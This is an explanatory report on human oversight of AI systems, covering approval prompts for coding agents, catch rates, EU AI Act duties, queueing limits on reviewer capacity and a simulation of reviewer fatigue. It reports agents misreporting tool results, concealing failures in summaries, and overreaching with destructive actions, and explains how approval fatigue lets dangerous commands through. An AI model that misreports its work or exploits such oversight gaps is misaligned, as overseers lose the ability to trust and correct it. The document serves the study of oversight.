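# Human review of AI decisions under high volume, model drift, adversarial prompts and tool misuse

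## What human review is and how its success is measured

In human review of AI, a person (the reviewer) checks an AI system's decisions or proposed actions and has the power to change or stop them. Examples include a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report and a software developer reading a command before letting a program run it. Researchers and lawmakers more often use the somewhat wider term "human oversight". Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system and intervene when they see reason to. Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

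Under that definition, success depends on how many errors the reviewer stops, not on whether a reviewer is present. Four stresses make errors harder to stop: too much to review, a model that gets worse without anyone noticing, inputs designed to deceive, and an AI system that misuses its tools.

### A developer at the approval prompt

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser, an email account or a database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a manual setting in which the agent pauses before it runs a command or changes a file and asks the user to allow or refuse the action. This request is an approval prompt.

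Suppose the developer has told the agent to repair a failing test. She allows thirty prompts in a row to list folders, open files and rerun the test. Approving the thirty-first would delete a folder of customer records that the agent has mistaken for temporary files. To stop the deletion, she has to read the command rather than assume it is like the others, and she has to know what the folder holds, or realise that she doesn't and check. This takes perhaps a minute, while her mind is on the test. When she clicks "refuse", the system must then block the deletion.

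*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, describes a study that Anthropic commissioned from a research vendor. The vendor put 1,053 paid professional testers through coding sessions and swapped one approval prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode, Anthropic's automated replacement for manual approval, stopped 89%. The 13.6% rate can't be assumed to hold for all reviewers, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and Anthropic released the figures in a post promoting auto mode. Still, most of the dangerous commands got through even though every session had a person in place to review them.

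One likely reason is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many approval prompts. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that users are trying to get their own work done with an agent's help while also being expected to judge the safety of each step, which slows that work down.

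### Before, afterwards or during

An approval prompt blocks an action until a reviewer answers, so an error she catches does no harm. But every item takes some of her attention, and the system is idle while she decides. Many organisations therefore use escalation, in which the system decides most cases alone and sends only some to a person. This saves a lot of work, but an error that the system does not flag never reaches the reviewer.

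In after-the-fact review, a person checks work that is already finished, as when a senior radiologist audits last week's diagnoses or a programmer reads an agent's completed code. The reviewer can work at her own pace and check only a sample, but she is looking for damage already done, and some of it is hard to see. A silent defect is an error in finished work that produces no visible failure, such as a calculation that runs without an error message but gives the wrong total. Even a defect she finds may be impossible to fix. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval for coding agents, gives some idea of how much depends on being able to undo changes. It includes tests of YoloFS, a set-up with no approver in which the agent could revert changes. Of the 66 dangerous runs in which the agent reverted something, 3 ended in harm; of the 36 in which it reverted nothing, 33 did. The agent did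 the reverting in these tests, but a human reviewer who checks afterwards needs a way to undo changes just as much.

In the remaining arrangement, the system runs while a person watches and can interrupt it. The reviewer has to notice trouble unprompted and within the intervention window, the time in which an action can still be stopped or undone. This is difficult because long stretches pass in which nothing happens. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which could be so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders.

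All three arrangements can operate on single cases, but some problems show up only across many cases. A radiologist may correct every faulty report she notices without learning that the tool now produces twice as many as before. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone follows the system's behaviour across many tasks and may have it retrained. They add a compliance layer, whose staff enforce legal and contractual duties.

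### What it takes to stop an action

Sterz and colleagues, drawing on philosophy and law, argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if she can affect the outcome, knows enough about the situation, controls her own conduct and has intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues divide the conditions more finely. They ask whether the relevant cues reach the reviewer, whether she notices them and interprets them correctly, whether she is able to act, and whether a workable intervention exists. In practice, these conditions mean that a reviewer needs information, competence, time, authority and an action that can still be stopped, and she will fail if she lacks any one of them.

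Much of a reviewer's information comes from the agent, so the reviewer has less to go on than it seems. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can misreport what a tool returned and produce summaries that conceal failures. A reviewer who reads only the agent's account is therefore not checking the work itself. They also argue that an approver needs the competence to assess each step as an expert in the task would, and they note that even experienced developers rely too heavily on an agent when they work in an unfamiliar programming language.

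In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items in a period, L is the reviewer time each item needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. A related measure is utilisation, the rate at which work arrives divided by the rate at which reviewers can finish it. Once utilisation passes 1, either the queue grows without limit or reviewers give each item less time than it needs.

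A reviewer can have formal authority without any real influence over the system. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that seem to influence the system but do not. Examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the reviewer's objections by default. Incentives can have a similar effect. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly.

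Each of the four stresses undermines these conditions in a different way. High volume leaves the reviewer less time for each decision. Model drift is a change over time in how a system behaves or how often it errs, caused by an update or a change in its inputs. It makes the reviewer's experience of the system out of date, so she keeps trusting it where it used to be reliable. Adversarial prompts are inputs written to make the system go wrong, and they may also corrupt the information the reviewer relies on. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task. Tool misuse is an agent's wrong or harmful use of its tools, whether through a mistaken parameter or through overreach, which is an action beyond what the user asked for or allowed. It often shortens the intervention window, since there is little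 left to stop once an email has been sent or a disk wiped.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and base rate

Two rates measure how well a reviewer performs. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions or harmful actions shown to the reviewer that the reviewer stops. The false alarm rate is the share of correct decisions or harmless actions that the reviewer stops. The base rate is the share of all reviewed items that are wrong or harmful, which is a property of the work rather than the reviewer.

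A hypothetical system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and 1% of them are wrong. Its reviewers catch half of the wrong decisions and object to 5% of the correct ones.

| | Reviewers object | Reviewers approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Correct decisions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All decisions | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

The reviewers stop 50 errors, let 50 through and raise 495 false objections. Only 50 of their 545 objections, about 9%, are right. Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false objections. If 10% of the decisions were wrong, reviewers with the same two rates would raise 500 justified objections and 450 false ones, so more than half would be right. An experiment in which many decisions are wrong can therefore make objections look far more trustworthy than they would be in a workplace where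 errors are rare.

The two rates also pull against each other. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, describes the pull by separating sensitivity, the ability to tell a flawed item from a sound one, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a reviewer requires before objecting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this to language models that audit recommendations, and the same quantities fit people. If H is the catch rate, F the false alarm rate, and z the function that turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, then

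d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where d′ is sensitivity and c the criterion. A lower c means a readier objector. The reviewers in the example have a d′ of about 1.64 and a c of about 0.82, so they are fairly reluctant to object. Suppose their manager tells them to be stricter, and c falls to 0 while d′ stays where it was. They now catch about 79 of the 100 errors. They also raise some 2,030 false objections a day in place of 495, and someone has to deal with every one. They have become no better at telling right from wrong decisions. For that d′ would have to rise, through better information, say, or more time per case.

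### What approval counts leave out

Organisations often know only how many items their reviewers approve or override. The reviewers in the example approve 94.55% of decisions. Someone who read nothing and objected to 5.45% of cases at random would have the same approval rate and would catch five or six out of 100 errors. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%, but so would someone who objected to one case in a hundred at random. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate is equally consistent with attentive users of a mostly harmless agent and with users approving requests without reading them. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing how many requests were harmful and how many of those users approved.

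A high objection rate is no better as evidence. *Shall We Approve?* reports that TS-Guard, an automated approver, blocked 38.9% of the commands in one set of tests, but it blocked the command that caused the harm in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks. Its false-block rate on the tasks' matched harmless "twins" was also 8.8%, so on this comparison its blocks did not separate harmful commands from harmless ones.

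Overall accuracy can also mislead. The reviewers in the example judge 94.55% of decisions correctly, but approving everything would score 99%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that accuracy and agreement with the AI do not show whether a system's design has shifted its users' evidence threshold.

Even a count of caught errors can be falsely reassuring. Naito writes p for the probability that an output contains an error and d for the probability that a reviewer detects it. With a daily volume of V outputs, reviewers catch Vpd errors and miss Vp(1 − d). In the example, both numbers are 50. If the daily volume doubles to 20,000 and the hurried reviewers' catch rate falls from one half to one quarter, the log still shows 50 caught errors a day, but the number missed triples to 150. Drift that doubled the error rate at the old volume would have the same effect if the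 catch rate fell by the same amount.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

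Deployers, the organisations that use a system, have a companion duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The law therefore includes most of the conditions for an effective intervention in some form. But neither article sets a minimum catch rate or a minimum time per decision, and an organisation could give its reviewers every listed power without knowing whether they stop anything.

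These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses under Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, which concerns AI in regulated products, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Systems already on the market by those dates generally must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

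### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence about reviewers suit different questions. Calculation can show that reviewers cannot properly review every item, however diligent they are, if the items need more time than the reviewers have. Naito also calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. But Naito calls the underlying constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and such calculations don't show how people behave as the workload nears the limit.

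A simulation replaces the human reviewer with either a set of equations with an assumed catch rate or a language model acting as overseer. Researchers can then run thousands of shifts and vary one factor at a time. The results depend on the assumptions, so if real reviewers tire faster than simulated ones, the results will be wrong, and researchers can't detect the error from the simulation alone.

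Experiments with human participants measure real behaviour instead of assuming it. The experimenters know which items are wrong because they put them there, so they can compute both rates directly. But participants usually have less at stake than people at work, and they may know they are being tested, as the testers in Anthropic's study did. The base rate is also artificial, because the experimenters choose it.

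Records from working systems reflect the real stakes and the real mix of cases. They show how often reviewers object, how long they take and what happened in known incidents. They usually lack the number of missed errors, which is needed to compute a catch rate. An organisation can get that number during normal work by deliberately planting known errors in the review stream. The resulting catch rate holds for the kinds of error the organisation thought to plant, and someone must make sure that any planted error the reviewer misses never takes effect.

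## How long a review takes and how many a person can do

Applying the capacity condition V × L ≤ C requires knowing L, the reviewer time that one item needs. For example, the Superior Court of Los Angeles County has its staff manually review as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt collection cases. In these requests, a company that bought a debt asks to win because the defendant has not responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court's research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case, in which they have to verify over a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages about 55 pages. The attorneys check companies' filings rather than an AI system's decisions, but like reviewers of AI decisions, they must find the few faulty items among many acceptable ones.

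Worledge and colleagues estimated the four minutes from the number of requests a week and the attorney-hours the court sets aside for them, without timing the attorneys. The figure is therefore an average over the caseload, and some files may get one minute and others twenty.

### Review times in other kinds of work

There are plenty of figures on code review, in which a programmer reads a proposed change before it enters the product, but many of them are not times per item. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company in July and August 2026, and the median respondent reported reviewing for 6 to 10 hours a week. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), the median among 100 respondents was about three hours. The two surveys covered different people, and Newman and colleagues invited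 only users who had recently commented on code, so the difference does not show that review time doubled or tripled in a year.

Other figures measure how long a code change waits. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) covers changes on two review platforms, Gerrit and Phabricator. The median change got its first response after four or five hours and entered the codebase after about 50 hours. These figures don't show how long a reviewer spent reading the change, which could have been ten minutes or two hours.

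*Defying the Odds* (2024) has data closer to what is needed to calculate capacity. It timed 35 participants as they reviewed three files of a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The mean was 69 minutes and the median 52, but the fastest participant took 7 minutes and the slowest more than six hours. When asked how long they needed per file, 10 participants reported more time than was measured and 16 reported less, which is a reason to treat the self-reported weekly hours with caution.

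Security analysts review alerts, which are automated warnings of a possible attack. A user study in *SherAgent* (2026) found that an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes to sort and investigate one high-severity alert. There is little evidence on less serious alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) notes that there is no standard way to measure analysts' effort and that industry figures mostly record elapsed time. Its model assumes 10 minutes for a low-severity alert: 2 for sorting, 5 for analysis and 3 for writing it up. Senior practitioners checked these values, which come from operational experience rather than timed reviews.

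The table converts these figures into the number of items a person could finish in six hours of uninterrupted reviewing.

| Item | Time per item | Basis of the figure | Items in six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default judgment request, court attorneys | about 4 min | Caseload and attorney-hours (Worledge and colleagues) | 90 |
| Default judgment case, trained annotators | 14.1 min | Average time spent applying written guidelines (Worledge and colleagues) | 25 |
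| High-severity security alert | 10–20 min | User study (*SherAgent*) | 18–36 |
| Low-severity security alert | 10 min | Assumption (*From Hype to ROI*) | 36 |
| Smart contract, three files | 69 min (mean) | Timed sessions (*Defying the Odds*) | 5 |

The range is so wide that a general rule for how many items a person can review a day would not be very useful. These figures also do not apply to content moderation or to insurance and benefit claims. A moderator may be judging a single short post, while a claims handler may have a long medical file to read, so an organisation would have to time its own reviewers on its own cases.

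Even moderate review times require many reviewers when volume is high. *SherAgent* describes an operation in which hundreds of high-priority alerts a day remain after automatic filtering. If there were 300 alerts and each took 15 minutes, reviewing them would take 75 hours a day and require 13 analysts who each review for six hours.

### The time people spend and the time a competent check needs

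The two court figures in the table differ by a factor of 3.5. Worledge and colleagues trained law students to apply detailed guidelines written with the court's own judges and attorneys, and these annotators averaged 14.1 minutes a case. A single annotator's answer was still not reliable enough to serve as the reference. Two annotators agreed on 88% to 97% of cases for the five requirements that at least one case failed, so the researchers used the majority answer from three independent readings of every case. Each reference answer therefore took about 42 minutes of work per case.

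An experienced attorney probably doesn't need 14 minutes, since the annotators were students recording many separate judgments for research. But four minutes seems too few. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment. Another 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the company should have had to correct first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the requirements the audit covered, although 6 had defects of the most serious kind. Reviewing 30,000 requests a year would take 2,000 hours at four minutes each, roughly one attorney's working year, and 7,050 hours at 14.1 minutes each.

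The audit shows that quick reviews missed serious defects, but it doesn't show that longer reviews would have caught them. In a later experiment by the same researchers, law students were more willing to reject bad cases than the court had been. The students had up to ten minutes per case, but they also had a checklist, so the extra time may not explain the difference.

Other evidence also links longer reviews to better accuracy, but it has similar problems. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. The chance of catching the defect rose with review time and fell as the change touched more directories. However, reviewers often look longer once they spot something suspicious, so in some reviews the discovery may have caused the extra time.

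Patent offices provide a better test because the employer sets how much time examiners get. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotion reduced the time they had for each application. They searched less and granted more applications, and the patents they granted were less valid on average. Promotion may also change an examiner's work in other ways, but lower validity is what one would expect if the lost time had been useful.

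How steeply accuracy falls as time shrinks is harder to say. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume a curve with diminishing returns. If a reviewer spends time r on an AI system's draft, the probability that an error remains undetected is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr),

where p₀ is the probability with no review, p∞ the part that no amount of review removes, and κ the reviewer's skill at checking. Suppose p∞ is zero and four minutes of checking removes half of the errors. Eight minutes then leaves a quarter of them and twelve minutes an eighth. Under these assumptions, an organisation that cuts its reviews from eight minutes to four doubles the number of errors that get through. The curve is plausible, but Bartolucci and Vivo did not fit it to data on real reviewers.

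### One reviewer with a queue

According to queueing theory, a reviewer who spends four minutes on each case will fall behind if 90 cases arrive at random moments over six hours, even though 90 four-minute reviews add up to exactly six hours.

A reviewer who needs four minutes a case on average has a service rate, μ, of 15 cases an hour. If cases arrive at an average rate of λ an hour, her utilisation is ρ = λ/μ. At 12 cases an hour, ρ is 0.8 and she is free for 12 minutes of an average hour. Some cases still have to wait, because several sometimes arrive together, or one takes fifteen minutes while others come in behind it, and she can't use the minutes she spent idle earlier in the day to catch up.

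The size of the delay depends on how irregular the arrivals and the reviews are. The standard textbook model assumes that arrivals are random, so that a case is equally likely to come at any moment regardless of when the last one came. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The average wait before a review begins is then

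W_q = ρ / (μ − λ).

With 12 cases an hour, the average wait is 0.8 divided by 3, or 0.267 hours, which is 16 minutes. With 14 cases an hour, it is 0.933 divided by 1, or 0.933 hours, which is 56 minutes. Increasing the number of cases by a sixth makes the average wait three and a half times as long.

| Cases arriving per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before review | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
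| 6 | 40% | 2.7 min | 0.3 |
| 9 | 60% | 6 min | 0.9 |
| 12 | 80% | 16 min | 3.2 |
| 14 | 93% | 56 min | 13.1 |
| 15 or more | 100% or more | no limit | no limit |

The last column comes from Little's law, under which the average number of cases waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. At 12 cases an hour and an average wait of 16 minutes, that is 12 × 16/60, or 3.2 cases. The law holds for any queue that is stable over the long run, even if arrivals aren't random or review times aren't exponential. A manager who finds that 30 cases are waiting on average, and that 12 arrive and leave every hour, can work out that the average wait is two and a half hours without recording any waiting times.

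When 15 cases arrive an hour, the reviewer has exactly as much work as she can do, but the backlog can still grow without limit. She can't make up for idle minutes, so she has no spare time to clear the cases that pile up when many arrive close together. At 16 an hour, the backlog grows by an average of one case an hour. A workable load for this reviewer is therefore well below 15. If cases can wait a quarter of an hour, it is about 12, or 72 cases in six hours instead of 90.

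### Several reviewers

Most organisations would respond to a 56-minute wait by adding a reviewer. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for building legal and organisational constraints into the software that runs an agent, gives the formula for c reviewers who share one queue of escalated cases:

W_q = P_wait / (cμ − λ).

The Erlang C formula gives P_wait, the probability that every reviewer is busy when a case arrives. Utilisation becomes ρ = λ/(cμ).

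If a second person joins the reviewer who receives 14 cases an hour, the average wait falls from 56 minutes to about one. Sharing a queue also helps when the workload grows in proportion to the staff. Two reviewers who share 28 cases an hour are as busy as one who handles 14, but the average wait is 27 minutes instead of 56. With ten reviewers and 140 cases an hour, it is under 5 minutes. Waits are shorter in a larger team because a long review occupies only one reviewer while the others keep taking cases.

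This advantage disappears if the reviewers can't replace one another. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models escalation similarly, assumes a pool of equally capable experts. If only one of a hospital's ten reviewers can judge heart scans, every heart scan has to wait for that reviewer.

The formula also gives the staffing needed for slower and more careful review. If each of 12 cases an hour took the 14.1 minutes that the court annotators needed, the work would keep 2.82 people continuously busy. Three reviewers could keep up at 94% utilisation, but the average case would wait 70 minutes. A fourth reviewer would cut the wait to about 5 minutes. An organisation that decides its four-minute reviews are too shallow may therefore need four reviewers where it used to have one.

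### When the wait outlasts the intervention window

A long wait matters most when an agent is about to act. Besanson compares the expected wait, W_q, with the intervention window, which he calls the reversibility window. If the wait is longer than the window, escalation fails however good the reviewers are, because their decision comes too late to help.

Besanson therefore wants the system to deny an escalated action by default if no reviewer can deal with it within the window. In his example, a purchasing agent may not place an order of €50,000 or more until a procurement manager has approved it. The system holds the order for up to ten minutes, then denies it if no manager has approved it. Allowing the order at that point would remove the human check whenever the managers were busy, which Besanson argues is the opposite of what Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires.

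Comparing the average wait with the ten-minute window is too lenient a test, though. Suppose one manager takes four minutes per order on average and nine orders arrive an hour. The average wait is 6 minutes, but in the same queueing model, 22% of orders wait more than ten minutes before the manager opens them, and 37% have no decision by then. Both shares would be somewhat lower if denied orders left the queue. Even if no order had to wait, 8% would run out of time because the review itself took longer than ten minutes. Designers should therefore check what share of cases gets a decision in time instead of relying on the average wait.

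Refusing by default blocks harmful actions in busy periods, but it also blocks harmless ones. In the example, the system would turn down more than a third of large orders only because the manager was busy, and staff would soon look for a way round it. The rule also depends on doing nothing being safe. That is usually true of a purchase order, but a request to shut off an overheating machine needs a different default.

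Besanson lists other remedies: more reviewers, an outright ban on the action so that no one has to consider it, or a tighter escalation rule that sends cases to a person earlier. A tighter rule can backfire because, by his analysis, it raises the number of escalations, and the wait grows ever faster as utilisation approaches 1. An organisation therefore can't sensibly choose what to escalate without also deciding how many reviewers it will have.

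### How faster tasks can lengthen the queue

So far the reviewer's time per case has been a given. AI assistance is supposed to reduce it, and one would expect waits to fall as a result. Bartolucci and Vivo show that they can rise instead. The wait depends on how much task times vary as well as on their average. For random arrivals and any distribution of task times,

W_q = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × S,

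where S is the average time per task and c is the standard deviation of task times divided by their average. Exponential times have c = 1, which gives the formula used above. If every task took exactly the same time, c would be 0 and the wait would be half as long.

In one example, a person takes one hour to do a task by hand, with little variation (squared coefficient of variation, c² = 0.10). With AI assistance, the system drafts the work and the person spends half an hour checking it. In 15% of cases, the check misses an error that later requires rework, which takes 2.33 hours on average. The average human time per task is therefore 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33 = 0.85 hours, a saving of 15%. But the time varies much more (c² = 1.25), because most tasks take half an hour and a few take several hours.

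AI assistance shortens the average task but makes task times more variable, so its effect on waiting depends on how busy the team is. When an average of 0.5 tasks arrive each hour, the average wait is 33 minutes if people do the work by hand and 42 minutes if the AI system helps. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the manual queue is close to overload and the average wait is about five hours, compared with about three with AI assistance. The waits are equal at 0.76 tasks an hour, and above that rate the saving in average task time outweighs the extra variation.

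AI assistance reduces an overloaded team's total work only if checking the output, plus the expected rework, takes less time than doing the task by hand. This holds in the example. If 1.1 tasks arrive an hour, the team can't keep up by hand, but it can if the AI system handles at least 61% of them. Above about 1.18 tasks an hour, the team can't keep up even if the AI system handles every task.

Bartolucci and Vivo use these numbers to illustrate a mechanism and did not take them from a workplace. Whether real AI assistance lengthens queues depends on how often errors get past checking and how much work they cause, and few organisations record either. If customers or another department have to deal with those errors, the team's own figures will include only the half hour of checking, and leaving out the rework can easily give the wrong answer.

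Bartolucci and Vivo also use the model to work out how much checking is worthwhile when the queue is long. Each minute of checking delays every task behind it, so it does more harm when the queue is longer. A reviewer who wants to minimise the combined harm from delay and missed errors will then skip the drafts that look least risky and check the rest more briefly. In one calculation, the reviewer approves without checking any draft with less than an 11% chance of error. When risky drafts become more common, and the queue longer as a result, the cut-off rises to 33%. The reviewer raises it to limit delay, not out of fatigue or carelessness, even though more drafts are now wrong.

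### Growing demand and fixed capacity

An organisation can clear a queue once by hiring more reviewers, but keeping up is harder if demand continues to grow. Naito considers an institution that caps its reviewers' total time to keep each review thorough, while the review time that submissions would need grows by a constant percentage every year. The institution can keep its backlog bounded only if it admits no more work than the cap allows. The share it admits is then the cap divided by demand, so it falls towards zero as demand grows. If demand starts equal to capacity and grows by 30% a year, reviewers can handle 27% of it after five years and 7% after ten.

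The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only while demand keeps growing at a compound rate and capacity does not. Naito restricts the argument to fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents, court filings and academic papers. In a hospital that uses AI for diagnosis, by contrast, the number of patients limits the number of cases, however fast the software is. Patent applications show signs of rapid growth. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, but a single month can't establish a growth rate.

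Software companies seem to be spending less time on each item rather than turning work away. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests (code changes submitted for review) completed per engineer. The company roughly reached the target after ten months, and by then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates at which developers reversed or later fixed changes stayed flat, so less thorough review did no visible damage, although those rates would not include defects that nobody noticed.

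Evidence from public code repositories is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks open-source AI projects and finds that, by June 2026, the rate of comments on pull requests had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for those with signs of AI use and to 46% for others. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the share of agent-written pull requests that nobody reviewed dropped from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. The two findings are compatible if more changes now get a review but each review is more superficial.

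AI tools that help reviewers could raise capacity as fast as demand grows, in which case the admitted share would not have to fall. But in a survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who did not. The most overloaded developers may be the most likely to use such tools, which would hide a real benefit.

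### How far the assumptions hold

The waits of 16 and 56 minutes rest on assumptions that real review work often violates, mostly in ways that make matters worse.

Random arrivals are probably the least realistic of these assumptions. Court filings bunch up before deadlines, and an agent that misinterprets its task can send a dozen similar requests within a minute. Bartolucci and Vivo give an approximation for irregular arrivals that replaces the 1 in their formula with a measure of the irregularity. If the gaps between cases have a standard deviation of twice their average, this measure is 4, and the wait rises from 16 minutes to about 40 at 12 cases an hour, and from 56 minutes to about 140 at 14 an hour. An organisation that can schedule cases to arrive at even intervals cuts the wait by about half.

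The arrival rate may also depend on how well earlier work went. In the simulation behind *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), coding agents escalate more often as technical debt (shortcuts in the code that make later work harder) builds up. A team that falls behind on repairs then faces more escalations, and a fixed λ does not account for this increase.

A little evidence suggests that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which the mean and standard deviation are equal. In the smart contract study, the mean was 69 minutes and the standard deviation was 71. But those times came from 35 people, so the spread may reflect differences between reviewers more than the variation one reviewer faces from case to case.

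The model also leaves out breaks. A reviewer who needs four minutes a case and stops for ten minutes in every hour completes 12.5 cases an hour, not 15. If one treats the breaks as slower work, the average wait for a case rises from 16 minutes to nearly two hours when 12 cases arrive an hour, and when 14 arrive she never catches up. However, the formulas give long-run averages, and a queue this close to capacity takes days of working time to build up from nothing. A team that clears its backlog every evening, for example with overtime, will have shorter waits than the formulas predict.

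Finally, the model assumes that the reviewer works at the same pace and with the same care however long the queue is. Real reviewers can speed up when they see a long queue. If the reviewer with 14 cases an hour spends three minutes on each instead of four, her average wait drops from 56 minutes to 7. Her manager will see a much shorter queue but can't tell from waiting times how many more errors she now misses.

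## Computer simulations of reviewers under load

The queueing model assumes that a reviewer takes the same care over every case. A simulation can instead use a formula for how accurate the reviewer is after a given number of reviews, and count the errors she misses in a stream of items.

### What a simulated reviewer needs

Whoever writes the simulation has to supply the items, a rule for choosing which of them the reviewer sees, and a formula for the chance that she judges an item correctly. If the formula gives 0.7 for a dangerous action, the simulated reviewer stops it in about 70% of runs.

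The items and the policy can come from real systems, but the formula for the reviewer's accuracy is usually a guess, because few researchers have measured how accuracy changes over a long run of reviews. The modeler has to decide how accurate a fresh reviewer is, when she starts to tire, how fast and how far her accuracy falls, whether breaks restore it, and whether hard items tire her more than easy ones. Leaving out a factor is also an assumption, since a formula with no term for breaks, for example, describes a reviewer who never recovers.

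### A reviewer who starts to tire after 25 approvals

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a person who approves a coding agent's actions. Turan assembled 125 actions, most of them hard to judge, and hand-labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing a person's approval and 31 as actions to block. The last two groups, 83 actions in all, count as dangerous. Some dangerous actions are disguised, such as an encoded deletion command, and some safe ones look alarming, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages.

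A program called the guard gives each of the agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model, Claude Haiku, scores the rest. Actions that score below a threshold run without review and the others go to the reviewer, so a lower threshold means more escalation.

The reviewer's reliability, her chance of stopping a dangerous action after ℓ reviews, is

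r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is her capacity, the number of reviews she can do before she begins to tire. With C = 25, her reliability is 1.0 at 25 reviews. At 50 reviews it is 1 − 0.02 × 25, or 0.5, and at 65 it reaches 0.2, where it stays.

Turan tried a range of thresholds for three values of C and recorded the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because the guard let them run or because the reviewer missed them.

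| Reviewer capacity C | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when everything was escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, the safest policy escalated fewer than 100% of actions. With C = 25, a guard that escalates 64% of actions sends the reviewer 80, and only about the last 15 reach her after her reliability has fallen to its minimum. If the guard escalates every action, about the last 60 reach her after that point.

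### Where the result comes from

A harmless action uses as much of this reviewer's attention as a dangerous one. Suppose the guard escalates one extra action at the start of a long session in which two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, as in Turan's set. Every later action is then reviewed one place further along the curve. About 27 dangerous actions fall within the 40 reviews over which reliability drops, and the chance of stopping each one falls by 0.02. The reviewer therefore misses about 0.53 more dangerous actions on average. Escalating the extra action makes the session safer only if that action has more than a 53% chance of being dangerous.

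Without fatigue, escalating everything would let the fewest dangerous actions through, because a reviewer with constant reliability stops some of those she sees and can't stop any she doesn't see. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people.

The result depends on both fatigue and the guard having some ability to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. If the guard chose actions at random, escalating everything would again be safest, because reliability never falls below 0.2 and each additional review would still sometimes stop a dangerous action.

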